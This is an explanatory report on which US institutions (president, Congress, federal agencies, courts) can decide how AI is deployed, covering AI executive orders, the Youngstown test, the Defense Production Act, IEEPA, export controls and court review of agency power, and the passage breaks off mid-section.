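# Who should decide how AI is deployed in the United States: the president, federal agencies or Congress

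## The ways the US government can decide a question about AI

In a January 2021 statute, Congress defined artificial intelligence (AI) as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). Deployment means putting such systems to use, as when a company releases a model to the public or an army connects one to its planning software. In the United States, several bodies share the power to allow, restrict, require or pay for these uses. A president can act within a day, but mainly on the government itself. Congress can bind almost anyone, but it needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's consent. Much of the argument over AI policy is therefore about who may decide and who should, and people who agree on a policy can disagree sharply about that.

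### Congress, the president, agencies, courts and states

Congress consists of the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100. It makes laws called statutes, which both chambers pass and the president signs, or which both chambers pass again over the president's veto. It also controls federal spending. Congress can use a statute to give an agency or the president the power to fill in rules or make decisions, which is called delegation.

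The president heads the executive branch and commands the armed forces. Any instruction from the president counts here as a directive, whether it is an order, a memorandum or a public statement that officials act on. An executive order is the formal kind, a written and published instruction to the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. Lawyers still accept the power, and presidents since George Washington have used it. But each order needs a source of authority, either in Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, or in a delegation of power from Congress. Presidents have used executive orders for purposes as different as improving customer service at federal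 offices and confining Japanese Americans in camps during the Second World War.

Agencies are the departments and commissions that do the daily work of government, such as the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission. They may regulate the public only under powers that Congress gave them. Some statutes let an agency issue an agency rule, a regulation that binds people outside the government. Most agencies answer to the president, and presidential directives usually take effect through them.

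Federal courts get involved when someone with a legal stake sues. Judges consider whether the president or agency had the power to act and whether the action violates anyone's rights. One tool they use to assess presidential power is the Youngstown test, which sorts presidential actions into three categories.

States pass their own AI laws, which Congress can preempt, or displace. An executive order cannot directly preempt a state law, but a federal regulation can, according to *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature. This distinction matters for Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to act against certain state AI laws.

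The main executive orders on AI are 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019); 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020); 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023); 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025); 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025); 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025); 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025); 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026); and 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The main federal statutes are the AI in Government Act (2020), the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (January 2021), the CHIPS and Science Act (2022), the Advancing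 American AI Act (2022), and the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025).

### Six instruments compared

Statutes and executive orders are the best known of the instruments, but officials have at least four others.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Procedure | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone its text covers, including companies, agencies and states | Both chambers pass the same text, then the president signs or vetoes it | A later statute, or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution |
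| Executive order | The president | The executive branch; outsiders only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over them | Signature; by custom, legal and budget review first; publication, with exceptions | A new order by the same or a later president, a statute in many cases, or a court ruling |
| Agency rule | An agency with a delegation from Congress | Those whom the statute lets the agency regulate | Usually public notice, a period for comments and a final text with reasons | A new round of rulemaking, a statute or a court ruling |
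| Guidance | An agency | Nobody outside the government by its own force | Usually no public comment | The agency withdraws or rewrites it |
| Purchase contract | An agency and a supplier | The two parties | Procurement statutes and regulations, usually with competition | Expiry, amendment or termination under its terms |
| Voluntary agreement | Officials and companies | As a rule nobody in law; a signer risks its reputation and goodwill | None fixed | A signer walks away |

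President John F. Kennedy set the procedure for issuing executive orders in a 1962 executive order. The Office of Management and Budget collects comments on a draft from the agencies concerned, then the Justice Department reviews its form and legality. The draft is then checked for clerical errors and sent to the president. Richards notes that a president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence, and that presidents have skipped them for significant orders. Congress does require executive orders to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless they affect only federal agencies and their staff.

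Agencies have less freedom than the president, because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires them to publish a proposal and consider public comments before they issue a rule that binds the public. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that courts cannot directly review the president's own actions under that statute, so opponents of a presidential order tend to wait until an agency carries it out and then sue the agency.

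Guidance can influence companies more than the table suggests. When an agency that can bring prosecutions publishes its view of good compliance, a company's lawyers will read it closely, whatever its formal status. Government contracts can also affect people who aren't party to them. Because the government is a large customer, its procurement power, meaning its power to set terms for what it buys and from whom, gives it influence over products that everybody else buys too.

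### Executive Order 14434: what a president can rename alone

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The instruction covers letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, and applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order is a good first example because the name change has few practical consequences, which makes the legal mechanics easy to see.

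The order changed no legal definition. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that SI, for the purposes of the order, covers what section 9401(3) already covers, so the order changed the government's vocabulary but not the reach of federal law. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also stay as they were until somebody amends them. A president can request and recommend draft legislation, but only Congress can amend section 9401(3), by passing a statute. The order therefore gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI and possible changes to the definition of AI. In the meantime, Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?*, companies must manage two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems.

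The order involved little formal procedure. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump had floated the name at the United Nations the week before and then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". An agency that wanted to impose the new term on private companies would have needed authority delegated by Congress and, ordinarily, a round of public comment.

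Two months later most officials were complying, though unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduced a project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then used "AI" four times. So even within the executive branch, a president who issues an order must then manage how agencies carry it out.

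The order has no force outside that branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed his own order keeping the term "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would not adopt the new term except for models at or near actual superintelligence. Companies and citizens break no law by saying "artificial intelligence", though Trump has called people who still do so "the enemy", as Giella reports.

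Executives of leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House on the same day, and sources differ on whether it was part of the order. Stanciuc describes a single document with Trump's signature and those of six technology leaders on its second page. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports the accord as separate, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, also lists two items. Their account is more plausible, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. The distinction matters because officials have to obey the president's order, while the companies joined the accord voluntarily and would break only a promise by leaving it.

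### How 34 senators can protect a president's policy

Congress can cancel most executive orders by statute, at least where the order rests on power that Congress delegated. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so in practice it usually needs the president's signature. According to Sehgal's briefing, the signature is always required.

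An override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) sets out. With every member voting, two-thirds of 435 representatives is exactly 290. Two-thirds of 100 senators is 66.7, which means 67. The president's allies need only hold the other side one vote short:

- House: 435 − 290 + 1 = 146 votes sustain the veto.
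- Senate: 100 − 67 + 1 = 34 votes sustain the veto.

More than a third of the members voting in either chamber can uphold a president's veto without help from the other chamber. Suppose the House originates a bill to cancel a presidential AI policy, both chambers pass it, and the president vetoes it. The House votes first on whether to override the veto because the bill began there. If 289 members vote to override and 146 vote against, the bill fails despite a majority of 143, and the Senate doesn't vote on the override. If 290 House members vote to override, 34 senators can still stop the bill.

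Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, so absences lower the number needed. Congress enacted the definition of AI in section 9401(3) as part of a large defense bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87, when 273 votes would have been enough, and the Senate by 81 to 13, when 63 would have been enough. The definition that Trump used in 2026 had therefore become law over his own veto. The override depended on the defense bill's very wide support in both parties, which few AI bills are assured of.

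Because of the veto, a president who can lawfully set a policy by directive may keep it in place even when a clear majority of Congress opposes it. A court can still strike down an order that lacks legal authority, even if 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto, support it. The veto's protection also ends when the president leaves office. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the longest of the AI orders, on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

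Congress can also limit what a president's order achieves by withholding money. In his first week as president, Barack Obama ordered the closure of the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. Congress later barred the use of federal funds to bring the detainees to the United States, in defense bills that Obama signed because he needed their other provisions, and the facility stayed open. The Congressional Research Service uses the case to show that an order alone may not achieve its aim.

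### The licensing example

A renaming is an easy case because it binds only people who already work for the president. A harder case is a rule requiring developers to get a federal license before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This hypothetical rule, called the licensing example below, would bind private companies, including any that sell nothing to the government, and would stop them from releasing models without a license, which is otherwise lawful.

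Mandatory licensing has supporters and opponents in office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that comes close to it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would go well beyond licensing by permanently banning superintelligence and setting prison terms of up to 20 years. Trump took the opposite position in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which includes a clause that the relevant section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

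The license would take a different form under each instrument. Congress could, within constitutional limits, pass a statute that requires every developer to get the license, names the agency that issues it and sets penalties. A president could issue an executive order telling agencies to design a license and to stop using unlicensed models, but a developer that released an unlicensed model would break no law unless a statute already gave the president or an agency power over the release. An agency could require the license by rule only if a statute gave it that power. It could also issue guidance recommending tests before release, or buy only from developers who submit their models for review. Developers could promise to submit their models in a voluntary agreement.

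The last two versions may be stronger in practice than in law. Few companies build frontier models, and if all of them want federal business and good relations with the White House, a president might, without a vote in Congress, get most of what a license would achieve. This approach would fail against a developer that declined to cooperate, which may be the developer a license is meant for.

### Questions to ask of any AI decision

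A reader who meets a new AI order, rule or bill can put six questions to it, in this order:

1. Whom does it bind? An instruction to federal staff, a condition on suppliers and a duty on every developer are different acts, even when the press release describes them in the same words.
2. What legal authority does it rest on? The answer should be a particular power in the Constitution or a particular section of a statute.
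3. How did the government handle earlier technologies that raised the same problem, and did it pass a law or manage without one?
4. Who has the better democratic claim to make this choice, a president elected by the whole country or a legislature that represents its parts and argues in public?
5. Who is likely to decide it well, given how fast the matter moves, how much expertise it takes and how long the answer has to last?
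6. If it needs a law, what should Congress settle in the text, and what should it leave to an agency?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. The first two answers nearly settle the matter for Executive Order 14434, because the order binds executive-branch staff and the president may tell them what words to use in their official papers. In the licensing example, the first answer is "private developers", and the rest depends on whether anyone in the executive branch already has the authority to stop them.

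## Finding the president's legal authority for an AI order

The order itself is the first place to check whether anyone in the executive branch can already stop a private developer. Most executive orders open with a sentence about authority, but it is usually too general to help. Executive Order 14110, as the Federal Register printed it, relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", which doesn't identify a specific law. The useful citation, if there is one, appears further down, near the provision that requires someone to act.

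A reader can trace an order in four steps:

1. Find the provision that imposes a duty, and note who has to obey it. Most provisions in most orders only instruct agencies.
2. Look for a statute named in or near that provision. In Executive Order 14110 the duty on private AI developers was in section 4.2, which cited the Defense Production Act.
3. Open the statute at the section that grants the power. Read the verb, the thing the verb applies to, the findings the president has to make first, and the date on which the power runs out.
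4. Check whether another statute forbids or restricts the same act.

If the order cites no statute for a duty, and nobody can find one that fits, the president's power to impose that duty has to come from Article II of the Constitution.

### What Article II gives the president

Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted". Section 8 lists most of them, including the powers to tax, to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and to raise armies and make rules for them. Releasing an AI model to customers across the country is commerce among the states, so Congress's power to regulate it is hard to dispute. Article II is much shorter, and only a few of its clauses matter for AI.

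The Constitution's vesting clause gives the president "the executive Power." Lawyers disagree about whether the clause merely identifies who holds the office's powers or adds some of its own. In a 2026 tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted that it may carry some "residual" powers over foreign affairs, and cited scholars on both sides. Such powers would fall far short of a power to write rules for domestic business.

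Under the take-care clause, the president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". This supports orders on how agencies should carry out statutes, such as an instruction to prosecutors to prioritize cases of AI-assisted fraud, but only where there is already a law to execute.

The commander-in-chief clause puts the president in charge of the armed forces, so a president can decide whether a military unit uses a particular model, within any rules Congress has made. The clause gives the president much less power over a company that sells to the public.

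### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on a president who goes beyond these clauses is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order cited no specific statute. In the trial court, the Justice Department defended it on inherent presidential power alone. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that a government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told the judge that courts could not control a president's use of that power in an emergency.

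Truman could instead have sought a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to delay the strike for 80 days. He could also have used the procedure for taking property in the Defense Production Act, then two years old, but the government's lawyers dismissed it as too slow and cumbersome. Taft-Hartley also hurt his case because Congress, while writing it, had rejected members' proposals to let the government seize plants in a labor emergency.

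On June 2, 1952, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that no statute authorized this seizure. He held that command of the armed forces did not allow Truman to take private property at home to keep production going. The take-care clause also counted against Truman, because a duty to execute the laws implies that somebody else makes them. In the order, Truman had announced a policy, given reasons for it and directed an official to enforce it, much as Congress would in a statute. Black concluded that this was lawmaking, which in good times and bad belongs to Congress.

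The rest of the majority was less strict. All five of Black's allies wrote their own opinions, and according to a reference entry titled *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has had the most influence. He sorted presidential actions into what lawyers now call the Youngstown categories:

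- **With Congress's authorization, express or implied.** The president has all of the office's own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. A challenger usually has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- **In Congress's silence.** The president has only the office's own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which Congress may share authority or nobody is sure who has it. Jackson thought the outcome here would depend more on events than on theory.
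- **Against Congress's will, express or implied.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and consists of the office's own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure under the last heading because Congress had passed statutes on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. A president can still win a case under that heading. In 2015 the Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a statute on passports because it found that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments. But nobody has a comparable argument that the Constitution gives the president sole control over the sale of software.

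Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent, which Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton joined, still makes the best case for emergency power. Congress had voted for and funded rearmament, and a steel stoppage would have defeated those laws. Vinson therefore read the take-care clause as a duty to keep rearmament going until Congress could decide what to do. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept its decision, but Congress did nothing. Vinson also listed earlier presidents who had acted before Congress did, including Franklin Roosevelt, who seized an aircraft plant in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War.

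His argument required an immediate danger to something Congress had already enacted, and a temporary measure that the president would drop if Congress objected. Truman's promise to do so mattered because Congress would otherwise have had to override a veto to stop him. An order holding back one dangerous model for a few weeks might meet both conditions, but a permanent system of AI regulation would not meet either.

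### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. The act originally gave him seven main powers. Congress let several expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The procedure for taking property that Truman did not use therefore no longer exists. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain.

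Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A president could use it to have a Pentagon order for computing power filled before other customers' orders. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

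Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. The president could use it to help build a chip factory or a data center, but not to forbid anything.

Title VII lets the president demand information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, a tiny sum for a frontier developer, or imprisoned for up to a year.

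The Act is broad because it defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, space and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Presidents of both parties have used that breadth. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration invoked the Act for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden also used it for clean energy. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump used it for oil in October 2026 after formally finding that energy shortfalls endangered national defense. It is therefore difficult to argue that AI, which the military buys and which runs in power grids and banks, lies wholly outside the Act. It is harder to determine what the president may make an AI company do.

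Most of the president's powers under the Defense Production Act are currently set to expire on December 11, 2026, so an AI order that relies on them can lose its legal basis without anyone repealing it. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap funding law, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031, limit Title I priorities to declared emergencies and disasters, and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000.

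### The duty to report models above 10^26 operations

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 is the main example of a president using the Act on AI developers. It told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

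Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For scale, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *The AI Executive Order* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations:

- 10^26 ÷ (3.14 × 10^23) ≈ 318, so the line was about 318 times higher than GPT-3.

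Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At its theoretical peak, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In real training, clusters run well below their peak speed, so they take longer. A Biden official said the model threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

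In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to notify it every quarter of relevant plans for the next six months and then answer its follow-up questions (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The bureau relied on its power to survey defense industries, and Inside Government Contracts (2024) describes the scheme as a mandatory industrial base survey. Trump rescinded the order before Commerce finished the rule, so no court ruled on whether the Act allowed it.

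The government had a respectable argument. Title VII gives the president broad power to collect information, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Such a study has to cover who can build the best models, what equipment they use, and how well they protect the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that the country can rely on models for its defense only if they can withstand cyberattacks and resist misuse by foreign adversaries. Congress also listed meeting "unique technological requirements" among the Act's purposes. The order required only reports and did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

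Critics thought the defense rationale was a pretext. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the president lacked authority to put these obligations on private companies. He said the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024). A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University also argued that the order stretched the Act. It noted that concerns about discrimination and lost jobs had helped drive the order, though neither has much to do with supplying the military.

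The disagreement is over the words "enforcement or the administration of" the Act. The government may collect information for the Act's own purposes, so each question in a survey needs a link to defense supply. Questions about computing clusters and the theft of model weights are clearly linked. Questions about red-team results are too, since a military buyer needs to know whether a product works, but the link weakens as the tests move toward harms to consumers. A court would probably have upheld much of the reporting duty and might have narrowed the rest.

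A president's power to request information from AI companies under the Defense Production Act is also weak precedent for using the Act to compel them to do other things. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made this point in Lawfare in February 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that Biden's order made it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but that the order relied on Title VII, and moving to compulsion under Title I would be an enormous escalation.

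### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then regulate or prohibit a long list of dealings "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise."

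The president could use IEEPA's "licenses" for AI only where the transaction involves property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest". That covers an American company selling a model to a foreign military, or a foreign AI service operating in the United States. In August 2023 Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. The law does not naturally cover an American developer with American customers. A president's lawyers might argue that foreign shareholders give the developer's property a foreign interest, but most large companies have foreign shareholders, so that reading would remove the limit for most of them. IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", which helped to defeat Trump's 2020 orders against the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as such materials.

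On February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs, including at least 10% on goods from every trading partner and, at one point, 145% on most Chinese goods. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the part interpreting IEEPA.

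The government's case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA. Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and that none of IEEPA's nine verbs concerns raising revenue. When Congress delegates tariff power, it mentions duties explicitly and limits the power. In nearly half a century, no earlier president had read IEEPA to authorize tariffs, which the majority treated as strong evidence that it didn't.

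The six justices in the majority disagreed about method. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast significance. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that a president who may block imports entirely may also take the milder step of taxing them, and that courts should not demand special clarity in statutes about foreign affairs. In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may hand over most of its powers to the president without limit.

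The decision does not stop presidents from applying old emergency statutes to new subjects. IEEPA mentions neither AI nor diamonds, yet the majority cited an order blocking diamonds from Sierra Leonean insurgents as a normal use of the Act. The tariffs failed because taxing was a new kind of power. An order banning transactions with a hostile country's AI lab would apply a familiar kind of sanction to a new target. But a licensing system for domestic software would be a new kind of power, and the long history without one would count against the president.

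Declaring an emergency may not help the president much. The government had argued that courts should read emergency statutes broadly. In a passage that only three justices signed, Roberts replied with Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one over Iran that is more than four decades old. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency over the president's veto, so 34 senators can block it.

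Gorsuch allowed presidents more latitude where the Constitution gives them a share of the power, as it does over the armed forces. A president relying on an unclear statute could therefore expect more sympathy from Gorsuch for an order about military AI than for one regulating the consumer market.

### Export control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the strongest legal basis for requiring AI licenses, but only for exports. It requires the president to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, including software and technology. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the phrase gives the president no power over sales from one American to another. The Act does cover the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which matters to AI labs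 because many of their researchers are foreign citizens.

Unlike IEEPA, the law requires no declared emergency, and unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no general expiry date. Congress also exempted decisions under it from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. The system normally works through licenses, so a president who requires one is using the power Congress described, and the tariff ruling poses little threat to that use.

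Commerce used the law on frontier models in January 2025, in Biden's last week in office, when it issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. Posting weights online in effect sends them to every country, but export regulations have generally left published software alone. A president who wanted to restrict such releases would have to change that policy and defend the change against free-speech claims.

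### The licensing example as a bare presidential order

Suppose a president orders companies to get a Commerce Department license before releasing a frontier model in the United States, and cites only the Constitution and the laws as authority. An American developer with American customers sues the commerce secretary, as the steel companies did.

The president's lawyers would look first for a statute, because authorization from Congress would put the order in the strongest Youngstown category. Their best candidate is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. They could argue that because advanced chips are in short supply and the government may decide who gets them, it may reserve them for licensed developers. The argument is clever but weak,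 because a finished model is not scarce and anyone who has it can easily copy it. The president would be using a chip shortage to control the release of models, and Congress would surely have mentioned such a power if it had meant to grant it.

If no statute fits, the president's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent and that events call for action. As evidence of the urgency, they could cite Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), which describes how recent frontier models can find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. As commander in chief, the president has good reason to keep such models away from people who would use them to attack military networks, and a developer that releases downloadable weights cannot recall them while Congress holds hearings. Congress has not forbidden licensing. The bill from Sanders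 and Casar does not change that, because a bill that never reaches a vote is much weaker evidence of Congress's will than the seizure proposal that Congress rejected in 1947.

The developer argues that the order is a general rule for private commerce with no end date, and that making such rules is Congress's job. Justice Jackson rejected the idea that command of the armed forces makes a president "Commander-in-Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Truman lost even though he wanted steel for a war that was already under way. An order without a statute behind it also carries no fines or prison terms, since only Congress can create federal crimes. The developer has the stronger argument, and a court would probably strike down the order.

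A president with the same worry has narrower orders available, with better prospects:

| Order | Source of authority | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| License for every domestic release | Article II alone | Poor |
| Short hold on one model that threatens military networks | Article II, with Vinson's emergency argument | Uncertain; better if the president reports to Congress and accepts its decision |
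| Reports on models before release | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Fair, where the questions concern defense supply |
| License to send closed weights abroad | Export Control Reform Act | Good |
| Ban on dealings with a hostile country's AI lab | IEEPA, after an emergency declaration | Good, apart from the exemption for informational materials |

Trump avoided the problem in Executive Order 14409. Arnold & Porter explain that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and that the order does not specify what happens to those who decline. Because participation is voluntary, the order does not need a statute authorizing the president to compel developers. Its clause against mandatory licensing would not stop a later president, who could revoke it by signing another order. The clause also would not help a developer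 in court, because it is a president's decision and the Youngstown categories depend on what Congress has decided.

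## What Congress can hand over to agencies, and how courts check it

A president who has no suitable statute may still have a suitable agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, may write rules against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and those words don't exclude AI. If an agency uses an old power like this on a new technology and a company sues, a court would normally ask four questions:

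1. Does the statute cover the matter, on the judges' own reading?
2. Is the claimed power so large that Congress must have granted it clearly?
3. Did Congress give the agency a principle to follow?
4. Did the agency follow the Administrative Procedure Act?

### Why Congress delegates technical policy

Congress can set a goal in a statute and let officials choose and revise the technical measurements. Executive Order 14110 similarly let the commerce secretary replace its reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Suppose Congress had fixed that number in a statute, and developers then learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The threshold would miss those models, and changing it would require a new law.

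Supporters of delegation have made this argument for a century. James Landis, a New Deal official, wrote in 1938 that agencies needed experts with the technical skill to carry out far-reaching legislation. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, reasoning that Congress could not do its job in an "increasingly complex society" without delegating power under broad general directives.

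Critics reply that expertise alone cannot settle policy. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a 2026 opinion that policymaking almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values. Engineers can estimate how often a model helps a novice with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority on how long that risk justifies delaying a useful product. Delegation also lets legislators vote for a popular goal and blame an agency for the downsides. Both sides accept that somebody other than Congress will have to fill in details, but they disagree about how much counts as a detail.

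### Does the statute cover the matter?

The Supreme Court set the current rule on reading agency statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal fisheries agency had required some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to put observers on boats but didn't specify who would pay for them in this fishery.

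Lower courts had ruled for the agency under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent. *Chevron* required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024).

On June 28, 2024, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* and a companion case. The vote was six to two in *Loper Bright*, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson sat out, and six to three in the other. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He also rejected the idea that Congress writes an ambiguous sentence because it wants an agency to resolve it, reasoning that many ambiguities are accidental and that judges are the specialists in resolving them.

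Judges may still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept it since. The Administrative Procedure Act also still requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy. If an agency finds that a model can write working malware, for example, a judge should not redo the tests.

Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion by letting it define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate where "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits. For example, if a law requires audits of "dangerous AI models" and says nothing more, judges will decide what "dangerous" means. Adding "as the Secretary defines by regulation" would let the secretary decide, within the limits set by the rest of the law.

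Justice Elena Kagan dissented, listing the rules for AI among the subjects on which courts would now play a commanding role. She thought Congress would usually want a specialist agency rather than a judge to fill technical gaps. Her objection is strongest for old statutes, because Congress wrote many of them while *Chevron* was in force and may have left gaps expecting agencies to fill them. Congress now knows the rule and can delegate explicitly when it writes an AI law.

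### Is the power so large that Congress must grant it clearly?

Even if a law's wording allows an agency's reading, judges may doubt that Congress meant to grant so much power. The Supreme Court first applied this principle by name, as the major questions doctrine, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had traditionally based them on measures that a plant could take on its own site, such as burning fuel more cleanly. In 2015 it instead set limits that assumed utilities would move production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to reshape the country's electricity supply. The three dissenters argued that Congress had chosen broad words so that the EPA could deal with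 unforeseen problems.

The U.S. Supreme Court listed that case with several others in the 2026 tariff ruling, and the pattern is easier to see side by side:

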